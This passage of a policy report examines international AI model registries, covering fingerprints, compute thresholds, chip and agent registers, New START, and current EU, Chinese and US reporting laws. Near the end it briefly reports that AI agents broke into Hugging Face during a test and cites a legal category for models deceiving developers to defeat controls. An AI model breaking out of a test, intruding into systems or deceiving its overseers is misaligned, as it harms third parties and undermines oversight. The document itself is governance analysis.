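A changed fingerprint may have an innocent cause. Scher and Thiergart report that developers often modify a model after outside testers receive it and before customers use it. A fingerprint shows that the model has changed, but not whether the change was a minor correction or the removal of a safeguard. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of each change, which inspectors could use to tell whether one version differs only slightly from another.

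These steps deal with three of the four subgoals. Comparing fingerprints shows whether the company described the deployed model truthfully, and the test record shows whether the model met the requirement. Sampling machines across a whole data centre helps reveal undeclared uses there. None of these steps would help inspectors find a cluster unknown to them.

### How the steps change for a ceiling or a pause

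Under a ceiling on training compute, a state breaks the rule when a training run passes the limit, whether or not anyone ever uses the model. The company would therefore file its registry entry before training begins, and inspectors would check the number of operations instead of a test result. They could repeat parts of the run, or compare the declared total with the number of operations the chips could have performed.

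The entry would also have to identify any earlier model the new one was built from. A company could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then train it further with another 5 × 10²⁵ and register the result as a new model. Each run is below a ceiling of 10²⁶, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the entry includes the earlier model's fingerprint, inspectors can add the two figures.

Counting training operations can cause disputes, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that its operator describes as 10²⁵ operations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures are legitimate, but if one side reports the first and the other measures the second, the discrepancy will look like cheating.

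A pause reverses the registry's role. On the agreed date, each state would deposit the fingerprints of all its existing frontier models, and the list would then close. Registering a newly trained model would mean admitting a violation, so inspectors would not expect new entries. They would instead check what was running on known chips against the list. Listed models could keep running, but the state would have to explain anything else. Further training would change a listed model's fingerprint, which inspectors could notice if the state ran the new version on a machine they checked.

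Most of the effort in verifying a pause would go into looking for undeclared work. Switching the chips off would make this much easier, because a chip that draws no power cannot train anything. Scher and Thiergart reserve this measure for emergencies and short transitions, since the same chips may be running services that people depend on.

### What international use adds to the registry

McKernon and colleagues designed their 2024 registry to inform a government about companies under its own laws. Their design omits or postpones several things that the checks described above need.

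| What the entry needs | What the 2024 design provides | Why other states need it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before training, with planned compute, dates and site | An entry before deployment | To object before a forbidden run is finished |
| A fingerprint calculated from the model's files | An identifier issued by the registry's staff | To tell whether two copies are the same model |
| Every major version, with the models it was built from | A full entry after a 20% change, otherwise only a name | To see which version passed the tests, and to add up its training |
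| Models used only inside a company or government | Nothing before deployment | To cover military, intelligence and research uses |
| The chips that trained the model and those that run it, with their sites | Total speed of the clusters and the name of any cloud provider | To know which machines to inspect |

States could give early notice by sharing what Harack and colleagues call a training plan. A complete plan contains the data, algorithms, settings and starting weights, which are enough to reproduce the model. Inspectors could examine it in a secure facility and then issue a digital licence that unlocks the hardware. Because a complete plan is among a developer's most valuable secrets, states might agree to share only part of it. They could also deposit a fingerprint of the plan and reveal the plan itself later, shortening the delay as trust grows. However, a false plan could then go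 unnoticed until the state revealed it.

Covering internal use matters more in an agreement between states than in a registry within one state. Scher and Thiergart expect other governments to notice a powerful model that a state uses widely in its economy, but they think two of the most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, could be hard to see from outside. An agreement that covered only public products would let a government keep its most capable model for these uses. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will resist registering such models. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state could at first exempt a few sites or tasks, and that the parties could reduce the number over time.

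The rules on versions also have to be stricter. The 20% threshold suits a government that wants to follow the general state of the industry, but an inspector comparing fingerprints needs an entry for each major version in use, because a little further training can change a model's behaviour while barely changing its size. Running a full set of tests on every update would be impractical, especially for models that developers update continually. States could require a new fingerprint for each version and new tests only after significant changes, but they would have to agree on which changes are significant.

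The sharpest conflict is over the location of data centres, which McKernon and colleagues would leave out of the registry to hide it from saboteurs. This is sensible for a national registry, because the government can find the buildings through its own planning and tax records, but a foreign inspector has no such records. Unless each registry entry is linked to particular chips, the inspector cannot choose machines to check or compare the declared work with what the chips could have done.

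Baker and colleagues consider the danger tolerable. They argue that declarations of which clusters a state owns are much less useful to a competitor than declarations of how it uses its chips, which contain the weights and algorithms that rivals would most like to steal. An enemy could use a list of clusters to choose military targets, but physical protection and the threat of retaliation would reduce that risk. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

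Harack and colleagues are less confident about armed forces, which may refuse to reveal the location of chips they regard as part of their military strength. They propose different rules for civilian and military chips, and describe hardware that inspectors could monitor closely without knowing exactly where it was. Keeping separate registers for models and chips would also help. A model's entry could carry only a code for each cluster, while a more tightly controlled chip register held the addresses. Someone who stole the model registry would not learn where the data centres were, but an inspector with access to both registers could still find the right building.

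### How much of this could work now

Supporters of the full system acknowledge that it does not exist. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent checks based on chips and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress on these checks. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to protect a fingerprint check against a determined state.

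Advocates of disclosure could reasonably ask why governments should wait, partly because some checks need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if states let them in, and that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues say much the same of interviews and whistleblower programmes, although they are unsure how well these would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

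Some of the extra information is also worth recording before anyone can check it. A fingerprint deposited on the day of a test will still be useful years later, when the technology for comparing it has improved. A company cannot create the same evidence afterwards, because a fingerprint deposited in 2030 cannot show which model the company tested in 2027. Harack and colleagues similarly recommend that states start tracking chips now, even if each keeps the information to itself until there is an agreement to verify.

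### New START

The nearest precedent for this kind of system is New START, a treaty that limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

Verification started from a shared database in which each government listed its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, and updated the figures every six months. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so the other side could follow it from base to base until its owner destroyed it. Between updates, the two governments notified each other of changes, often within five days. They also gave 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory.

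Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. The hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so the inspection might expose any false number they gave. According to the US State Department, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

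These inspections tested whether the declarations were correct. Each side relied largely on its satellites to look for missiles missing from the database, and the treaty forbade interference with those satellites. The limits did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, so even perfect verification would have left much of both arsenals uncounted.

A state can obey a treaty's limits while making its conduct hard to observe. AI agreements will face this problem, which an earlier treaty, START, also dealt with. Harack and colleagues note that START required each side to broadcast the data from its missile test flights openly so that the other could receive them. They suggest that an AI agreement could similarly prohibit states from overwhelming inspectors with too many or needlessly complicated declarations.

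The comparison with missiles is limited because models can be copied. A missile's identifier belongs to one object, whereas every copy of a model has the same fingerprint, so inspectors can use the fingerprint to identify a model they have found but not to determine how many copies exist. For AI, the closest equivalent to the missile is the chip, which inspectors can count and number. This is another reason why a model registry would need links to a register of chips.

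New START also showed that a shared database may not be enough to confirm compliance when inspections stop. The two sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Both sides kept exchanging data throughout. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. By then, American inspectors had not counted the warheads on any Russian missile for two and a half years. The State Department reported early the next year that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022.

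Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped supplying data, though it said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its data and notifications in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

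## The case against making models the thing registered

Models are harder to register than missiles because developers retrain, copy and combine them all the time, while a missile stays the same from one inspection to the next. Two honest officials could look at one company's work and disagree about how many models it has. Critics of model registries would rather register the companies that build advanced AI, the chips they build it on, or the AI agents that act on people's behalf.

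### Registering developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers, whatever models they build. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten American firms are at the frontier. New York's new law likewise registers developers.

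Some failures would leave every entry in a model registry unchanged. A foreign power might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build a powerful model of its own. A saboteur on an AI company's staff might disable its safety systems. Danger can also come from combining two models. A company might have a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither might look alarming in its own entry, but someone who used both could be far more dangerous.

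Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks rather than drug manufacturers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, since a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a drug riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its products can become unsafe overnight if its internal processes fail.

Covering the developer also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. The company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a change to the surrounding software.

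A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous capabilities spreading to smaller developers.

The proposal has a further weakness between states because it relies on spending recorded in company accounts, and a government could hide a programme by paying for it through a ministry or an army laboratory. A billion dollars also buys more engineers in some countries than in others. Foreign inspectors could use a list of developers to decide whom to interview and where to look, but they could not learn from it whether anyone had trained a model above an agreed limit.

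### Registering chips

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI, built with anything like current methods, would lead to human extinction. To prevent this, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's companion website, would have states ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the old US reporting threshold, and register chips so that inspectors could enforce the ban.

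The register would cover every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

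In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend a very similar scheme. Frontier training needs expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips. They argue that the danger would depend on how many chips remained unmonitored, even if those chips soon became a minority. They also doubt that states could rely on remote monitoring of chips whose location they did not know, since an owner could decline to install the monitoring software.

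This is a strong case for verifying limits on training, but it is weaker once a dangerous model exists, because a state may need far fewer chips to run a model than to train it. Scher and colleagues want states to stop before that point, and acknowledge that governments would otherwise have to control the use of models as well, which would require more intrusive measures.

Even the draft treaty relies on more than chips. A state would have to report every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it began, supply the training code and an estimate of the compute, and hand over copies of the model on request. This amounts to a registry of training runs. A run is easier to define than a model because it has a start date and uses a measurable amount of compute.

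### Registering agents

An agent's danger depends partly on what its user lets it do. The same model could be harmless in a chat window and very harmful with a bank password, an administrator's credentials and an open internet connection. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in October 2026 that access to a model does not necessarily give a complete picture of the risks, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. Before deploying an agent in the public service, Singapore's government considers which systems and data the agent can reach, what it may do with them, and what would happen if it exceeded its instructions.

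Hadfield wants governments to register agents as well as models, but for a different reason. A company that does business in an American state must register an address where people can serve it with legal papers, but someone cheated by an autonomous agent may not know whom to sue. Registration would tie the agent to a responsible person or company. Revoking the registration could also serve as an off-switch, as it would for a model.

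Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design, produced at a workshop in August 2026. Each agent would carry an identifier that, like a car's licence plate, means little to a stranger but lets the registry find the person responsible. A separate profile would record what the agent may do and which models it uses. The design could begin with voluntary industry standards and would need no new government body.

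Singapore is studying whether it needs a national registry of AI agents. The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* reports that a member of parliament, Tin Pei Ling, proposed one on 4 November 2026 that anyone could use to check an agent's identity and authority. The government replied that it was first working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether the internet's existing address system could serve this purpose. The four companies had demonstrated a way to verify agents across independent platforms in October, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*. The government will use the results to decide whether to create a registry. It is already building a register of the agents that its own 150,000 public officers use, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls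 out AI agent registry* (2026).

Agents are even harder to count than models. A user can copy one, split it into several versions or merge it with another, and some exist for only milliseconds. The legal article *How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts agents into lasting individuals with stable goals. Governing the agents' own behaviour through law would require thick identification.

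For most international purposes, it would be enough to identify who is responsible for an agent. If an agent from one country attacked a hospital in another, the two governments would want to know who had deployed it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. A registry could provide that information. It would do little against a government that deliberately sent out unregistered agents, and it would not reveal how much computing went into the models that agents run on.

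### When two models count as one

A model registry needs a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one, which all these proposals avoid. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Registering them all as one model would miss important differences, but requiring a separate entry for each would make the registry useless. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act does not clearly define a model or specify how much change creates a new one, so it is uncertain whether the law covers some modified models.

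A registry could use one of three rules to decide when a new entry is needed. A weights-based rule requires one whenever the weights change. A compute-based rule requires one when a new model's training crosses a threshold, or when further training of an old model exceeds a set share of the original compute. A capability-based rule requires one when a model does much better on agreed tests or gains a listed dangerous ability.

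| What the developer does | New entry under a weights-based rule? | Under a compute-based rule? | Under a capability-based rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a copy (trains it further on selected data) | Yes, however small the change | Only if the extra training exceeds the set share | Only if tests show a large enough gain |
| Compresses a copy so that it runs on cheaper hardware | Yes | No | No, since compression rarely adds ability |
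| Trains a new model on another model's outputs | Yes | Only if the new model's own training crosses the threshold | Yes, if it reaches the agreed level |
| Combines several registered models in one system | No | No | Yes, if the system does much better than its parts and testers examine it whole |
| Gives the same model more computation for each answer | No | No | Yes, if testers allow it the same extra computation and it does much better |

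The weights-based rule is the simplest to apply, but its results are the least informative. If a developer stores each weight in one byte instead of two, the file shrinks by half and its fingerprint changes completely, although the model may behave almost exactly as before. The rule would require a new entry for this change, but not for a system of a hundred registered models that together could do something none of them could do alone.

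For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos propose a threshold of 15% of the original training compute. They derive it from a known relationship between compute and a model's prediction error. Reducing the error by 2%, which they treat as the smallest reliably detectable improvement, requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, an increase of 14.4% that they round up to 15%. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, so the rule would exempt almost everyone who does it. Compute from repeated rounds would be added together, so a developer could not avoid the rule by dividing a large increase into small steps.

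Even with the cut-off, a developer could use more compute than a fixed threshold without the model counting as above it. For example, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tune it with another 1.3 × 10²⁵, or 14.4% of the original compute. The total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶, but the fine-tuning would not count, so the model would stay below a threshold of 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, so no percentage can separate harmless adjustments from important ones in every case.

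Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, creates a larger gap. The new model learns from finished answers instead of repeating the older model's training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the compute needed by up to about ten times, and suggest that regulators adjust for this when they apply a threshold. Regulators might then treat a distilled model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train as if it had taken as much as 2 × 10²⁶. But an inspector would have to know that the model was distilled, and its weights do not openly identify the model it learned from.

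The weights-based and compute-based rules both have the most difficulty with improvements that come from using more computation when a model is run. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Letting such a model work longer improves its answers on many tasks without changing its weights.

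The capability-based rule handles this case best, provided that the registry records how much computation the testers allowed. It also comes closest to what governments care about. But it gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, and nobody can apply it until the model exists. Rival states would also have more trouble agreeing on a test score than on a count of operations. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers two shortcuts, looking at the fine-tuning data or at how the developer releases the modified model. But data about biological weapons can be hard to separate from ordinary biology data, and a rule that covered only some kinds of release would encourage developers to choose the others.

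### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Even if everyone agreed on what to count, models below a fixed compute threshold would become more capable as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimates McKernon and colleagues cite imply a factor of 2.5 to 2.8.

The small yearly differences between these rates compound. Three years after a government set a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could match the threshold model with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the fastest rate, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ at the slowest. The threshold would have to fall between 16-fold and 27-fold to cover models of the same capability. By late 2025, Scher and colleagues had already identified near-frontier models, including DeepSeek-R1, that took only 4–5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

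These rates are averages over many years, and progress can be much more abrupt. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The parties to an agreement might get little warning of another such change.

Estimates vary far more when they include the computation a model uses to produce answers. Pistillo and Villalobos find that giving a model 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation for each answer can often make up for about 100 times less training. A company might find that too expensive for millions of customers, but a government could afford it for a few important tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan report an OpenAI researcher's claim that o1's approach was equivalent to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The researcher was describing OpenAI's own product, and the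 figure cannot be combined with the yearly rates because the gain requires extra computation each time the model is used.

A chip register would also become less effective as algorithms improved. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so leaving them unmonitored looks safe. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in under seven months. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues fear that home computers would eventually become dangerous. They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which is much more intrusive than registering chips or models.

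### The reply from registry advocates

Hadfield expected the threshold to change and accepted that smaller models might turn out to need regulation. Under the draft treaty, the head of the new international agency could change a threshold immediately if delay would threaten security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of states approved it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would also let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

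But whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. Hadfield's threshold marks the limit of what governments know, so it could rise as new models became more powerful and older ones more familiar. A ceiling meant to prevent a dangerous capability would have to fall as efficiency improved. An agreement with both purposes would need a registration threshold separate from the ceiling, because a single number would eventually fail at one of them.

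Lowering a threshold also covers more developers. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of training at 10²⁶ FLOP at roughly $100 million. At the same prices, a threshold 16 to 27 times lower would cover runs costing about $4 million to $6 million, which many more companies could afford. Governments would also disagree about when to lower a ceiling, because a state with many chips but ordinary algorithms would lose more from the change than one with few chips and excellent algorithms.

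Advocates have a better answer to the problem of counting models. McKernon and colleagues accept that the line between one model and the next can be unclear, and their model families are meant to make precise boundaries matter less. They also want developers to report changes that would not create a new model, such as weaker security for an old one. A registry could also borrow from medical device regulation. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a device together with a plan for future changes, so that the manufacturer can retrain the software within the plan's limits without applying again. An AI developer could similarly declare its expected updates in advance and file a new entry only when it went beyond them.

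Governments could register more than one kind of thing. An agent's profile could list the models it uses, each model's entry could list its developer and the model it was trained from, and a record of the training run could identify the chips. A distilled model would have its own entry with a link to its teacher, so officials would not have to decide whether the two were the same model. These links would depend on honest declarations, but they would give inspectors more places to look for contradictions.

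### Which obligations each register could serve

The best thing to register depends on what states have promised.

| Obligation | Most useful register | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Chips, together with planned runs | Runs on hidden chips |
| A ceiling on training compute | Chips and runs | Capability gained through better algorithms or more computation at use |
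| Tests before deployment | Models, with a description of the system that testers examined | Abilities that the tests did not reveal |
| Minimum security for weights | Developers, and every site that holds a copy | Stolen copies, and copies that a developer fails to declare |
| A pause in training | Chips | Small clusters, and research that needs few chips |
| Tracing the source of an incident | Agents | Agents that nobody registered |

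The case for registering chips is strongest when an agreement limits training. Two states that wanted only a pause would need little more from a model registry than its closed list of existing models. But states that promise to test models before deployment need a record of models, even if they never agree on exactly when a modified model counts as a new one. A list of companies or chips cannot show whether the model now in service is the one that passed, and an agent's profile can show this only if it refers to a particular version of the model.

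## What registration and reporting laws already collect

The European Union, China and three US states already require AI developers to register with or report to a government, and the US federal government runs a voluntary process. European legislators wanted to protect safety and rights, Chinese officials wanted control over services that shape public opinion, and the US states wanted early warning of catastrophes. None of these regimes exists to verify a treaty, but the records they collect are the closest thing to a working model registry, and any agreement signed soon would have to build on them.

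### What each regime requires

| Regime | Who files | What triggers it | When | Main fields | Who sees them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or designation by the European Commission | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | Architecture, parameters, data, compute, energy use, test results | The Commission's AI Office, on request; the public sees a list of models | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
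| EU database of high-risk systems | The system's provider, and public bodies that use it | Use in a listed field, such as hiring | Before sale or use | Contact details, name, purpose, status | Mostly the public | As above |
| China's algorithm and generative AI filings | The provider of a public service | Power to influence opinion or mobilise people | Within ten working days of launch; generative services also need a security assessment | Provider, field of use, type of algorithm, self-assessment | The internet regulator; the public sees a list | Suspension and a fine of 100,000 yuan |
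| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | At release; every three months for internal use; 15 days after discovering an incident | Release date, languages, outputs, uses, restrictions; risk assessments from large developers | The public for release reports; a state office for the rest | $1 million per violation |
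| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents; large developers register by 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus the company's addresses, owners and contacts | The public for release reports and a list of registered companies; a state office for the rest | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours for incidents; large developers file from 2027 and have yearly audits from 2028 | Similar to New York's, plus an auditor's report | State officials; the public sees a redacted audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
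| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers who volunteer | A classified test of cyber capability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Access to the model | Federal agencies | None |

The three state laws share most of their definitions. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes operations used for any fine-tuning and other major changes the developer makes to an earlier model, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into two runs.

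Yet the developer never has to state the total. The report it publishes with each new model gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

New York requires the same report under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It also requires companies to register, but not models. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file its business names, addresses, owners and three contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. One filing, renewed every two years,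 covers however many models the company trains.

The duty to register also depends on revenue, so a well-funded start-up may be exempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training at 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $100 million, and investors could provide that much to a company with almost no revenue.

Illinois's law, passed in July 2026, goes further than those of the other two states. Only Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its obligations. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general and publish a redacted version (Cooley, 2026). It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026),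 so inspectors under a later agreement might still be able to consult it.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that expressly requires a figure for training compute. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable of causing large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must also test these models, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt it.

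The timing of the EU notice is unusually useful to a verifier. In the earlier example of a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run on 30,000 chips, training would last about 116 days but pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on the tenth. Even a developer that claimed not to have expected this would have to notify the Commission by about the 24th day. A developer that had planned the run would know from the start that the model would cross the threshold, so its notice would be due sooner.

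The EU's separate database of high-risk systems is much less useful for this purpose. It covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or school admissions, and Convergence Analysis describes it as little more than a contact directory that accompanies more extensive rules.

Registration in China also depends on how a model is used. Three sets of rules, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, require a filing if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A weak chatbot open to the public may therefore need a filing, while a far more powerful model used only in a weapons laboratory does not. The published rules set no compute threshold and do not list training compute among the details for an algorithm filing.

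Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, selects models by their capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that a classified test of cyber capability determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", a term that officials had until 1 August to define. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days to examine the model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency designates the models, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

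The order's text rules out any compulsory licence or advance clearance, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* shows. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that the process could still be close to compulsory in practice, because companies that refuse would risk damage to their reputation and national security scrutiny. Later that month, the government's export controls on Anthropic's models showed that it had other ways to stop a release.

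### The federal reporting rules that lapsed

The United States briefly had a reporting regime better suited to verification. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned training above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected their models' weights, who owned and held those weights, and how the models performed when testers tried to provoke dangerous behaviour.

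Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of that speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days at its theoretical top speed, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The government would therefore have known the locations of the sites best able to carry out a run above the 10²⁶ threshold, as well as which companies were planning one.

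The quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would also have covered activities planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Neither the state laws nor Executive Order 14409 replaced the duty to report clusters.

### How the laws work in practice

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and within the month it sent out two sets of requests for information. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

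The duty to publish those summaries began in August 2025, so some of the companies may have been a year late. Others may have done nothing wrong, because models already on the market then have a longer transition period. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients or their countries, but according to Arab 48, Chinese companies were among them.

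Mondaq's article calls the requests binding, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". That heading suggests something milder than a formal decision. But the Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model for ignoring such a request or answering it misleadingly.

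The requests also showed that a regulator may learn little from what companies volunteer. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to a story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient, and then sent formal requests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life.

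New York is at an earlier stage. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, so none has missed the deadline yet. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would deal with companies that do not register. The fine of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. Under its own rules, the EU could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million.

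The state will also learn about internal models slowly. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that each summary is due within 30 days of the quarter's end. If a company identified a risk on 2 January, the state might not hear of it until 30 April. The 116-day training run in the earlier example could start and finish in that time.

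California's law has been in force since January 2026, but the public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. CalMatters (2025) explains that people cannot obtain the reports through public records requests and that the state will publish its first account of them in 2027. New York's first annual report is due a year later and will give only anonymous, combined information.

China has the most experience with filings. Its internet regulator announced that 302 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Another 105 applications that relied on models already filed had registered with local offices in 2024 under a simpler procedure. These figures count services on the market, so they don't show how many models Chinese developers have trained.

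### What counts as an incident

The state laws define a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that the authorities may never learn of serious events. In California and New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition. Anyone verifying an agreement on minimum security for weights would need to know about such thefts.

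Loss of control over a model likewise counts only if someone dies or is injured. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

The July break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to classify under these rules. Nobody reported injuries, and a developer could argue that the agents escaped during a test. A regulator could reply that the test was meant to measure hacking, not to get the agents to defeat the developer's controls. Even if that argument succeeded, the regulator would have to show that the agents had used deception and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Two governments that adopted the same definition could easily disagree about whether such an event needed a report.

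### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada's federal government published its first register of the AI systems it uses in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Each entry gives the system's name, purpose, users, status, capabilities, data sources and results, along with who developed it and whether it uses collections of personal information.

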